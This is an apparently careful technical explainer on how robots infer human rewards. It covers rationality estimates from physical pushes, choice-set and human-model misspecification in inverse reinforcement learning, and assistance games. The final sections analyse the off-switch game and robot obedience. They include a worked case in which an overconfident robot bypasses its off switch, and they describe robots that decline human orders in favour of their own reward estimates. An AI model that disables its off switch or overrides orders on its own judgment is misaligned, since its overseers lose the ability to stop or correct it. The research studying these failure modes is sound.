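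In the third scenario, with a different starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes also happened to steer clear of the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Others ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body, and their demonstrations led to low confidence in every hypothesis. Combining the two kinds of demonstration kept the overall confidence low. If everyone had steered clear of the laptop, the data would not have revealed the error.

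The fourth scenario had the opposite problem. The robot had the right feature but could not recognise it in a single demonstration. It added up the distance from the table over the whole trip, so the best path by its measure drops at once to just above the tabletop and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as they normally would. They understood "close to the table" differently from the designer, and the robot treated the difference as noise.

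### Measuring the wasted effort in a push

The robot can compute a posterior over pairs of θ and β from demonstrations because it can process them afterwards. The calculation is too slow to run while a person is holding the arm, so Bobu and colleagues first estimate β without considering θ, then use that estimate to decide how much to learn.

In the Boltzmann model, the probability of a push u_h that bends the path to ξ_h is proportional to

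exp(β[θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖u_h‖²])

where λ sets how much the person minds the effort. The shortcut assumes that she first decides which feature totals she wants and then chooses a push that produces them. All the pushes she could choose at the second stage lead to the same features, so θ·Φ has the same value for each of them and cancels:

P(u_h | Φ(ξ_h), β) = exp(−βλ‖u_h‖²) / ∫ exp(−βλ‖u‖²) du

The integral covers only the pushes that produce the same features as hers. Bobu and colleagues replace this restriction with a heavy penalty for producing different features, so that they can integrate over all pushes, and then apply Laplace's method around u*, the push that achieves the same features with the least effort. The penalty is zero at u*, and a Gaussian integral in k dimensions is proportional to β^(−k/2), where k is the number of dimensions of the push. So

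log P = −βλ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²) + (k/2) log β + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

−λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²) + k/(2β) = 0

and therefore

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

The bracketed term is the effort she wasted if she only wanted to change those features. A large value suggests that she was trying to do something else.

Suppose a push has a downward and a sideways component, and only the downward one changes the cup's height. The robot measures only height, with k = 2 and λ = 1. The push that produces the same height with the least effort then keeps the downward component and drops the sideways one.

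| Push | Down | Sideways | ‖u_h‖² | ‖u*‖² | β̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, mostly down | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 4 | 4 |
| Firm, mostly sideways | 0.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Very firm, mostly down | 4 | 1 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Gentle, mostly sideways | 0.25 | 1 | 1.06 | 0.06 | 1 |

The first two pushes are equally strong, but most of the effort in the second does not help lower the cup, so its β̂ is much smaller. A person who wants the cup further from her body would push the second way and lower the cup a little by accident.

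The last two rows expose a weakness in the estimator. It measures wasted effort in absolute terms, so a very firm push that is well aimed gets the same score as a gentle push in the wrong direction. At the other extreme, a push straight down wastes nothing and makes β̂ infinite, unless the robot has a prior that favours moderate values. (Bobu and colleagues note that such a prior is often appropriate.)

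Since θ has dropped out, β̂ also doesn't depend on whether any sensible person would want the change, so a push that lifts the cup straight to the ceiling would count as well explained.

### From an explanation to an update

A binary variable E connects the two stages. E = 1 means that some θ in the hypothesis space explains the push, and E = 0 means that none does. (The 2018 paper calls the same variable relevance.) The robot never observes E directly. It treats β̂ as indirect evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

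P(E | β̂) ∝ P(β̂ | E) P(E)

with even odds at first. Write p for the resulting P(E = 1 | β̂) and ΔΦ for the feature difference Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r).

The robot then needs the probability of the features she produced in each case. If E = 1, it uses exp(θ·ΔΦ), the approximation behind the feature-difference update. If E = 0, the features carry no information about θ, and the robot treats them as random variation around those of its own plan. With d features, their probability density is

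g = (ν/π)^(d/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

where a larger ν means a narrower spread. With a Gaussian prior of variance α around the current estimate θ̂, the MAP estimate is the θ that maximises

log[p exp(θ·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)g] − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / (2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the general update:

θ̂′ = θ̂ + αωΔΦ, with ω = p exp(θ̂′·ΔΦ) / [p exp(θ̂′·ΔΦ) + (1 − p)g]

The fraction ω is the probability that the robot can explain the push, after also taking the features into account. If P(E = 0 | β̂) is zero, then p = 1 and ω = 1, and the formula becomes the feature-difference update. Robots that use that update therefore behave as if they could explain every push. If p = 0, the weights don't change.

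The new estimate θ̂′ appears on both sides, so the robot has to solve for it numerically. Take one feature with a difference of 0.5, and let θ̂ = 0, α = 1 and ν = 1. If the push is certainly explained, the new weight is 0.5. Suppose instead that β̂ is so low that unexplained pushes produce it nine times as often as explained ones, which makes p = 0.1. The density g is √(1/π) × exp(−0.25), or about 0.439. Putting θ̂′ = 0 into the right-hand side gives ω = 0.202 and a new weight of 0.101. Putting that back in gives 0.105, and further rounds hardly change it, so the robot makes about a fifth of the full update.

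During a task, the robot repeats these steps:

1. It feels a push and computes the bent path ξ_h and its features.
2. It searches for u*, the easiest push with the same features.
3. It computes β̂ and looks up the probability that the push is explained.
4. It updates the weights and plans a new path.

People often change several features by accident, so the robot runs the β̂ calculation separately for each feature. Unlike one-at-a-time learning, this allows that the person may not have meant to change any of them. Planning is the slow step, and the robot doesn't check for another push until planning is finished.

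### Single pushes with known intentions

To use the update, the robot needs P(β̂ | E), the distribution of β̂ for explained and for unexplained pushes. Bobu and colleagues measured this with 12 new participants. The arm followed a fixed path without learning, and each person corrected it once per trip. The instructions were to change the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its orientation, so the researchers knew what every push was for.

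The researchers then recomputed β̂ for the recorded pushes while changing which features the robot knew about, so the same push could count as explained in one calculation and unexplained in another. Explained pushes had significantly higher values of β̂ (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes had values near zero, while explained ones averaged higher and varied widely, since some people push more skilfully than others. A low β̂ can therefore also come from a clumsy attempt to change something the robot does measure.

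Unexplained pushes also changed the robot's features by a non-negligible amount, so a robot using the ordinary update would have learned from these accidental changes. For each feature, the researchers fitted one chi-squared distribution to the β̂ values from explained pushes and another to those from unexplained pushes, and used these distributions in the next experiment.

### Learning during the task

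Another 12 people then corrected a robot that updated its weights as they pushed. In two tasks it carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot's reward model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both the ordinary and the general update, without knowing how either worked. They saw the robot's original path and the desired one before they began.

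| Measure | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with the general update (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less with the general update (p = 0.0025) |

Here regret is the difference between the feature totals of the desired path and those of the path the robot took. The weights moved further under the ordinary update because they tended to oscillate. In one example, a person pushes on the robot's wrist to keep a cup upright, but the robot measures only the cup's distance from the table. Each push also raises or lowers the cup slightly, so the robot changes its target height for the cup.

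In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the general update (p = 0.0046), but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push on the wrist keeps the rest of its behavior unchanged but still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright.

The results are good evidence that the method prevents some damage when a feature is missing. They are weaker evidence that it does no harm when the features are complete, since a small loss might not reach significance with 12 people. The calibration study had used the same kind of arm and covered height and orientation, the two things people corrected here. The experiment doesn't show how well the curves would work for a different task or group of people.

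### What a low β cannot tell the robot

A low β means that the robot's model of the person is wrong, but Bobu and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann model itself. Suppose someone in a wheelchair wants the cup lower but can reach the arm only from the side. She pushes at an awkward angle and gets a low β̂ because u* is a push straight down, which she cannot make. The robot learns little from her even though it measures height, the feature she is correcting. With a poorly chosen threshold, it might ignore her altogether while learning readily from someone who can stand over the arm.

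The method can also miss an error completely. In the earlier example with three paths, the person cares only about tilt and never takes the lowest path. The best fit is a weight of +1 on height with β = 0.83, which describes a slightly careless person who likes height. This value of β gives little reason to suspect the model, but under that model, the chance that she would never take the lowest path in fifty trips is only 0.2%. A test of the whole pattern of choices would detect this mismatch, but β only adjusts how random the model's predictions are.

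The same masking can happen with a push. If she presses the cup straight down to keep it away from a hot lamp, no effort is wasted, so β̂ is high. The robot learns that she likes low paths and will carry the cup low even in rooms without a lamp.

Bobu and colleagues expect varied data to help, since one wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain a person's behavior across many different situations. Varied data helped somewhat in their third demonstration scenario. A single push lacks that variety, and the robot has to decide immediately whether to learn from it.

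### The calibration the update depends on

The person who sets up the robot also has to choose ν, and the result is sensitive to it. In the worked case, where the robot believes there is only a 10% chance that it can explain the push, the new weight depends on ν as follows:

| ν | New weight |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.097 |
| 40 | 0.499 |

If ν is very small, the model for E = 0 spreads its probability so widely that the features the robot observed get almost none. If ν is very large, the model puts almost all its probability on feature changes near zero, so a difference of 0.5 is nearly impossible under it. In both cases g goes to zero, ω goes to one, and the robot makes the full update despite a low β̂.

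For the same reason, no single ν suits pushes of every size. With ν = 1 and p = 0.1, a feature difference of 2 gives a new weight of 1.997, almost the full update. The robot discounts a small accidental change but learns almost fully from a large one, even though a large accident does more damage. A designer could limit this problem by scaling the features so that changes of that size are rare.

The update also depends on the robot's current weight. With the other settings as in the worked case, a push with a difference of +0.5 raises the weight by 0.155 if it starts at +1, but by only 0.068 if it starts at −1. The model for E = 1 better predicts a push that agrees with the current weights, so the robot gives more probability to having understood it. A robot that starts out wrong is therefore slower to accept a doubtful correction than one that is already right.

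Bobu and colleagues recommend adjusting ν on the single-push data until the weights barely change for unexplained pushes and change properly for explained ones. λ matters less because it rescales every β̂ by the same factor, so P(E | β̂) stays the same as long as the robot uses the same λ as in calibration.

Both ν and P(β̂ | E) therefore require pushes whose purpose someone already knows. The researchers could get these by telling people what to correct, and they could create examples of E = 0 because they knew which features to withhold. In a home, nobody knows which features the designer forgot, and the unexplained pushes may not resemble those in the laboratory. The researchers couldn't automate the calibration and left that for future work.

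### One β for each feature

A single β treats a demonstration as careful or careless in every respect. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own coefficient β_i:

P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i Φ_i(ξ))

In one example, a person concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and avoiding collisions, and her path passes a laptop at varying distances. She cares about the laptop, but controlling everything at once is hard. Only the product β_i θ_i affects the demonstrations, so the robot can't tell whether she is indifferent to the laptop (θ_i near zero) or wasn't paying attention to it (β_i near zero). More demonstrations given in the same way would not settle this.

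The robot can at least find the features that raise the question. People tend to keep a feature steady if they are attending to it, so the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares the result with simulated behaviour in which the feature did or didn't matter. The variances roughly follow chi-squared distributions, like the β̂ values in the earlier work, but this calibration uses simulations instead of labelled human pushes. A language model helps exclude features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or collecting more data.

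This means more work for someone who has already struggled to demonstrate the feature. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows her two trajectories and asks which she prefers. Before the first question, it edits the Gaussian posterior it learned from her demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the features she attended to, discards what it learned about those she neglected, and sets the weights on irrelevant features close to zero. The most informative questions are then about the neglected features. The robot also tells her to concentrate on these features when she answers, and interprets her answer as if she had ignored all the others.

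In simulation, the edited prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it more. The edit helps because a robot that starts from the unedited posterior has to use its first questions to correct false conclusions about the neglected features.

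Both methods assume that the robot's list of candidate features includes the ones that matter. If tilt is missing from the list, the robot can't ask about it, and the variance test can even be misleading. If the only way to keep the cup level is to carry it at a certain height, its height will vary little between demonstrations, and the robot will conclude that she was attending to height.

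## All human input as choice, and errors in the model of the chooser

A low β can come from a missing feature or from a wrong model of how the person chooses. To study errors in that model, researchers first needed a common way to represent every kind of human input.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed that a demonstration, a push, a written reward and even the press of an off switch are all choices, though the person may not think of them that way. To interpret one, the robot needs a choice set C, which contains the options she had, and a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or a button. She then picks option c with probability

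P(c | θ, C) = exp(β θ·Φ(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β θ·Φ(ψ(c′)))

where the sum runs over the options c′ in C. If ψ(c) is a distribution, Φ(ψ(c)) stands for its average feature totals.

| Human input | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every trajectory she could have shown | That trajectory |
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | That trajectory |
| Push on the arm | Every change of joint positions she could have made | The robot's path, bent to fit the change |
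| Improved plan | The robot's plan and her version | That plan |
| Proxy reward | Every reward she could have written | The robot's behaviour under it in training |
| Switching off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or finishing the planned path |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction she could have given | All trajectories that obey it, with equal probability |
| Praise or punishment | Praise, or punishment | What the robot did, or what she expected it to do |

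The proxy reward row gives the likelihood used in inverse reward design. The formula also covers Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning if each option is a single action and Q* replaces the reward. As β goes to infinity, the formula becomes the constraints θ·Φ(ψ(c)) ≥ θ·Φ(ψ(c′)) for every alternative c′, which are those of maximum margin planning without the margin.

Some methods need small changes to fit. The row for pushes leaves out the effort penalty that Losey and colleagues use. The last row does not treat praise as a number to maximise, because experiments have found that people praise and punish relative to what they expected.

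The common form also gives sensible readings of ambiguous input. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so, and the denominator includes that alternative.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the Boltzmann model. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, and on average falls short of the best reward by ε. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all the distributions that meet this condition, and β falls as ε rises. In the earlier example of two paths whose rewards differ by 0.4, a person who loses 0.05 on average takes the worse path one time in eight, which corresponds to a β of about 4.9.

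### The same three conditions

The formula still requires the person's reward to be in the hypothesis space, her choices to follow the Boltzmann model and the robot's choice set to match hers. Suppose these conditions hold and a robot arm is about to carry a cup over a laptop. Finishing the trip adds 1 to her reward, and passing over the laptop lowers it by either 3 or 0, with equal probability. She switches the robot off, which gives a reward of 0. With β = 2, she switches it off 98% of the time if she minds the cup passing over the laptop and 12% of the time if she doesn't, so the posterior probability that she minds is 89%.

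The posterior is still 89% if she switched the robot off because the cup was tipping and the robot doesn't measure tilt, or because she is nervous of robots and switches off anything that moves quickly. If the robot believes she could have pushed the arm around the laptop without effort and still had the trip finished, the posterior falls to 65%, because a person worried about the laptop would probably have pushed. But if she was across the room and couldn't reach the arm, the robot has discounted good evidence.

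Jeon and colleagues suggest that robots also learn from a person's choice of which kind of input to give, which they call meta-choice. They propose that a robot multiply the likelihoods of different inputs and ask for whichever kind it expects to be most informative. In their simulated grid worlds, demonstrations were most useful at first, and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. They warn that an implicit choice set is risky because nobody observes it and the robot may get it wrong.

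### Options she never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined that risk. In their example, a shop sells an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts and a cheaper, plainer one that holds more. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

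Suppose a bargain hunter prefers the plain packet by 1, a lover of packaging prefers the flashy one by 1, and β = 2. If the robot starts from even odds, its probability that she loves packaging rises to 88% after she buys the flashy packet once and above 99.99% after she buys it five times. With the correct choice set, the probability would stay at 50%, because buying the only packet she saw is no evidence of her taste.

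If the person picks something outside the set of options the robot assumes she has, the robot can detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore studied cases where her pick is in both the robot's assumed set and her actual one. They classified these cases by how the two sets overlap and by whether her set contained the best option across both. For each class, they generated six random pairs of sets in each of four simulated grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person always chose the best option in her set.

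| Robot's choice set, compared with hers | Was the best option open to her? | Robot's typical confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Yes | Too high | 0.04 |
| Larger | Yes | Too low | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| Larger | No | Too low | 0.23 |
| Partly overlapping | No | No clear pattern | 2.06 |

Regret is the reward lost compared with a robot that knows the human's true choice set, so it is negative when the error helps. The median was zero in every class, so the wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

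The confidence results are surprising because, if a person chooses perfectly, adding alternatives can only rule out more weights, so a robot that assumes too large a choice set should be too confident. With a finite β, extra alternatives can raise or lower the robot's confidence. In the earlier example of the path close to the tabletop, an extra option lowered it.

The first two rows of the table are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such errors cancel on average. The proof assumes that the person would pick the same option from either set, and that giving set X to the person and Y to the robot is as likely as the reverse. Swapping the sets then reverses the sign of the regret, so the expected regret is zero. The result doesn't apply to a designer whose mistakes are all in the same direction, for example because she always forgets that people overlook things.

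The worst error occurs when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set. Suppose she has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If the robot's set contains her route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route she rejected, the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava. Freedman and colleagues found that this complete reversal requires partly overlapping sets, because a larger set that included all her options would contain the worse route she rejected. The peanut shopper is an exception because she had only one option, so her choice can be the worst in a larger set too.

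They suggest giving the robot a large choice set, which makes the worst case less likely. A set built only from optimised paths, like the 1,500 that Bobu and colleagues sampled, may leave out the poor options a person really weighed. But a larger set can also do harm. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people may take "goal" to mean the end, so she demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot's set also included a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and the robot's regret was 0.67. A large set protects against reversal, but the robot still needs to work out which options the person noticed.

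### Small errors in how she chooses

Even with the right choice set, people depart from the Boltzmann model in systematic ways. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared several of these departures in random decision problems and a simulated driving task. When the robot knew how the person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped. Treating everyone as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 impaired inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did. In one example, a person who plans at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't see a larger one further away. A robot that models her as a Boltzmann chooser infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

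No model of a person will ever be exact, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct reward weights. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one negative and one positive result on this question. They measured the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from the person's behaviour, and the error in the weights by squared distance.

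The negative result holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. There is always a possible person who differs from the model by as little as one likes, whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones, and whose true weights are far from those the robot infers. The distance can be at least half the width of the weight space. (The theorem as printed puts the squared error above half the squared width. That is impossible if the inferred weights lie in the middle of an interval, where the construction gives a quarter.)

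Suppose a person can carry a cup at any height from 0 to 1 metre, and the robot sees her carry it at 0.3. In the robot's model, people who like low cups choose heights near 0.3 with a probability density of 2, and people who don't care have a density of 1 everywhere, so the robot favours the first hypothesis by two to one. But suppose the density for people who don't care is actually 10 within a band a tenth of a millimetre wide around 0.3. The correct odds are then five to one that she doesn't care. The band contains only one in a thousand of their choices, and the divergence from the model is only 0.0014.

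The construction places such a band at every recorded action only after the demonstrations are known. A person with these quirks would rarely produce a dataset that falls entirely inside the bands, even though her probability density is highest there. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the case adversarial and unlikely in practice.

### When the error stays bounded

Their positive result requires the model to be strongly log-concave, meaning that the log-probability of every action curves downwards as θ varies, at a rate of at least c. It also requires a unique best-fitting θ. Then, on average over datasets,

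‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D

where D is the divergence of the model, at her true weights, from what she does in the states she visits. With unlimited data the proof is short. Let L(θ) be the average log-likelihood under the robot's model, with its maximum at θ̂. Because L curves downwards at a rate of at least c,

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) ≥ (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ*‖²

The left side equals the divergence at θ* minus the divergence at θ̂. Divergence is never negative, so the left side is at most D, and rearranging gives the bound. Hong and colleagues also assume strong log-concavity for the person's real behaviour, but this version assumes it only for the robot's model. The bound on the squared error is proportional to D, so halving the bound on the distance between θ̂ and θ* requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

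Log-concavity fails if an action becomes less attractive as a weight rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a small grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The bound also fails to constrain a weight whose feature never varies, because c is then zero. This happens to the weight on lava, for example, when no available path touches lava.

The robot with three paths shows how the bound applies when a feature is missing. The robot inferred a weight of 0.83 on height when the true weight was 0. Omitting tilt counts as an error in the model of the person's choices, with a divergence D of 0.41. If the weights can range from −1 to 1, the smallest variance of height under the model, c, is about 0.42, and the bound on the squared error is 1.9. The actual squared error is 0.70, so the bound holds, but it rules nothing out because the largest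 possible squared error is 1. The bound is useful when D is small compared with c, and leaving out what someone cares about most makes D large.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for two biases. If the person is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes, D grows at most in proportion to her error. The same holds if she discounts the future too heavily. But the constants can be very large. With the values from their grid worlds (five actions, a discount factor of 0.98 and a top reward of at least 3), an error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound on D of at least 750.

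Their experiments are more encouraging than those constants. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping into lava or undervalued distant rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to play. The error in the inferred reward shrank steadily as the bias did. The researchers also trained a policy to imitate ten real players, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As they moved the robot's model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate, with no sudden large errors. In each experiment, the robot had to infer one number, whose true value was always among the candidates.

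### Errors that leave the best behaviour unchanged

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, takes a different approach. It asks which errors in the model leave the inferred reward equivalent to the true one, given unlimited data. One of its theorems concerns a robot that assumes the Boltzmann model with Q*, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. The inferred reward is guaranteed to have exactly the same optimal policies as the true reward if and only if, whatever the true reward is:

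- the person takes every action with some positive probability, and
- in each state, her most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones.

The "if" part is easy to prove. The robot finds a reward under which the Boltzmann model reproduces her behaviour. In that model, the most probable actions are those with the highest Q* under the inferred reward. By assumption, these actions are also optimal under her true reward. So the same actions are optimal under both rewards, however badly the model describes her mistakes.

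The agreement covers only the best actions. Suppose three paths have true rewards of 0, −1 and −1.1, and the person takes them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With β = 1, the robot infers rewards of 0, −0.69 and −1.79. It correctly identifies the best path. But given a choice between the middle path and a coin toss between the other two, it picks the middle path (−0.69 against −0.90), while the person would prefer the coin toss (−0.55 against −1).

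If the inferred reward must rank all policies in the right order, the Boltzmann model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum-entropy model for uncertain outcomes tolerates only a wrong weight on entropy. None of the standard models, including the Boltzmann model, guarantees that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies if the robot has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. They also don't guarantee that the inferred reward will lead to the right behaviour after the transition probabilities change, even if the model of the person is perfect.

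The discount factor matters because of a transformation called potential shaping. Take any function κ of the state and any constant k, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

k[γκ(s′) − κ(s)]

Over a whole trajectory, each discounted bonus cancels against the next penalty, leaving only −kκ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The addition therefore favours no policy over another, and two people whose rewards differ only by it behave identically if they discount by γ. At another discount factor γ′, the cancellation is incomplete, which leaves an extra reward of k(γ − γ′)κ(s′) for each move. With γ = 0.99, γ′ = 0.98 and k = 10,000, this is 100κ(s′), which can outweigh everything else in the reward. A negative k reverses the sign of this extra reward, so the same behaviour at 0.99 is compatible with nearly opposite rankings of policies at 0.98.

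The original paper left the case of nearly correct discount factors to later work and assumed that they would give similar rankings. The calculation shows that the rankings need not be similar if rewards can be arbitrarily large.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaced the earlier yes-or-no equivalence with a distance. To compare two rewards, they remove the parts of each that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale what is left to length one, and take half the distance between the results. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if their rescaled versions are opposites. A model is ε-robust to an error if the robot is guaranteed to infer a reward within ε of the true one. They conclude that very mild errors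 in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward, which seems to be the opposite of Hong and colleagues' conclusion.

| Error in the model of the person | Rewards considered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny bias at exactly the recorded actions | Any θ in the weight space | θ̂ can be off by half the width of the space |
| Any error with divergence D | Strongly log-concave in θ, with one best fit | Average squared error of at most 2D/c |
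| Wrong probabilities, but the best actions remain the most probable | All reward functions | Optimal policies are correct |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | All reward functions | Ranking of policies can be almost reversed |

Part of the difference lies in how the researchers measure error. Suppose a person would take one of two paths 50.1% of the time, but a slight bias lowers this to 49.9%. With β = 1, the inferred advantage of that path changes from +0.004 to −0.004. Hong and colleagues use squared error, which here is a negligible 0.00006. Skalse and Abate's distance is 1, the maximum, because the two rewards rank the paths in opposite orders. They object to plain distance between rewards because it can be tiny when the rewards disagree about everything and huge when one is merely a multiple of the other. Their own measure ignores how much is at stake, so the distance is 1 even if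 0.004 is trivial to the person and the reversal does her almost no harm.

The effect of an error in the model of the chooser also depends on which rewards the robot considers possible. The discount example needs a reward with terms in the thousands that almost cancel. A robot with three features and bounded weights usually can't represent such a reward, and most priors would give it a low probability. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* confirms that restricting the rewards can remove negative results. For example, if only one transition ever earns a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because it no longer affects which policies are best. Hong and colleagues' assumptions of a unique best fit and strong log-concavity rule out the same kind of ambiguity. Skalse and Abate reply that most real problems have no unique best fit, and that nobody has shown when strong log-concavity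 should hold.

A designer who restricts the reward to a few features makes the robot less sensitive to errors about how the person chooses, but also makes it more likely that her reward is missing from the hypothesis space. None of the guarantees removes that risk. Skalse and Abate allow any restricted set of rewards, but they assume that the true one is in it. They also assume that the robot's model can reproduce all the behaviour it sees. This assumption fails when a person avoids only the path that tips the cup, because no weight on height reproduces her choices.

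### Learning how she chooses

The remaining option is to improve the model of the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work that adds known human tendencies to the model, such as risk aversion and hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Merker and colleagues offer a more recent and narrower fix, which uses a separate β for each feature.

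A robot could instead learn the model from data, but it can't separate what a person wants from how she chooses using her behaviour alone. In the Boltzmann formula, reversing the signs of both θ and β leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who usually takes the low path may like low paths and choose well, or like high paths and reliably choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest combinations of reward and model are badly wrong. The robot therefore needs some assumption about how people choose before it can learn what they want.

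## Orders the robot may decline: obedience under a wrong reward model

A push moves the robot's arm even if the robot learns nothing from it, but an order has no effect until the robot carries it out. If the robot treats orders as evidence about θ and then takes the action that scores best under its estimate, it will decline an order to do anything else. A feature missing from its reward model can therefore make the robot refuse an order as well as learn the wrong weights.

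### A reason to accept the off switch

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward but only the person knows θ*. Researchers call it CIRL or, more recently, an assistance game. The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them. If it learns that she wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her, not for itself.

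*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to a robot with a switch that the person can press and the robot can disable. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, which gives her a reward of U. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for her to either let it proceed or switch it off.

The robot arm from the earlier example is about to carry a cup over a laptop. Finishing the trip adds 1 to the person's reward, and crossing the laptop subtracts 3 if she minds. The robot now assigns a 20% probability to her minding.

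| Robot's choice | She doesn't mind (80%) | She minds (20%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, if she never makes mistakes | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Waiting is best because she stops the trip exactly when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person always chooses correctly. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

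If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 2, she lets a good trip go ahead 88% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.70, more than the 0.4 from acting at once. With β = 0.25, waiting is worth only 0.30, so the robot acts at once. This can be sensible, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

For a Gaussian belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

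σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is its derivative, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decision depends on U. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it equally often but at random.

The robot's reason to wait therefore shrinks as it becomes more certain. In the example with β = 2, it stops waiting once its probability that she minds falls below about 6%. Suppose the robot has correctly learned from earlier trips that she doesn't mind, but today its grip has slipped and the cup is tipping, which the robot can't measure. It is nearly certain that U is 1 and expects her to press the switch only by mistake, about 12% of the time, so it bypasses the switch and spills the coffee.

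### Obeying her or acting on an estimate

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to all kinds of orders. In its model, a supervision POMDP, the person orders an action at each step, and the robot chooses its own action after hearing the order. Most of the results concern a simpler repeated game in which each round's situation is independent of the last and the reward is linear in the features.

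Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the human's order. The autonomy advantage is the average reward of what the robot does minus the average reward of what the human ordered, so a robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero.

With a correct model, a robot that plans with the posterior mean never has a negative autonomy advantage, because it picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders it has received, and the human's current order is always one of the options. The advantage is zero on every round only if the robot always obeys, and the best robot always obeys only if the human never makes mistakes. The proof of that last result requires the prior to give the true θ nonzero probability.

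Other estimates of θ do equally well in the long run if they converge to the true value. The autonomy advantage then approaches its largest possible value, and obedience approaches the fraction of the person's orders that are optimal. In the earlier choice between two paths with β = 5, a robot that knows θ* would disobey the 12% of her orders that pick the worse path and gain about 0.05 per trip on average. In simulations, the robot could eventually gain more from disobeying when the person was less careful, but it took longer to learn from her orders.

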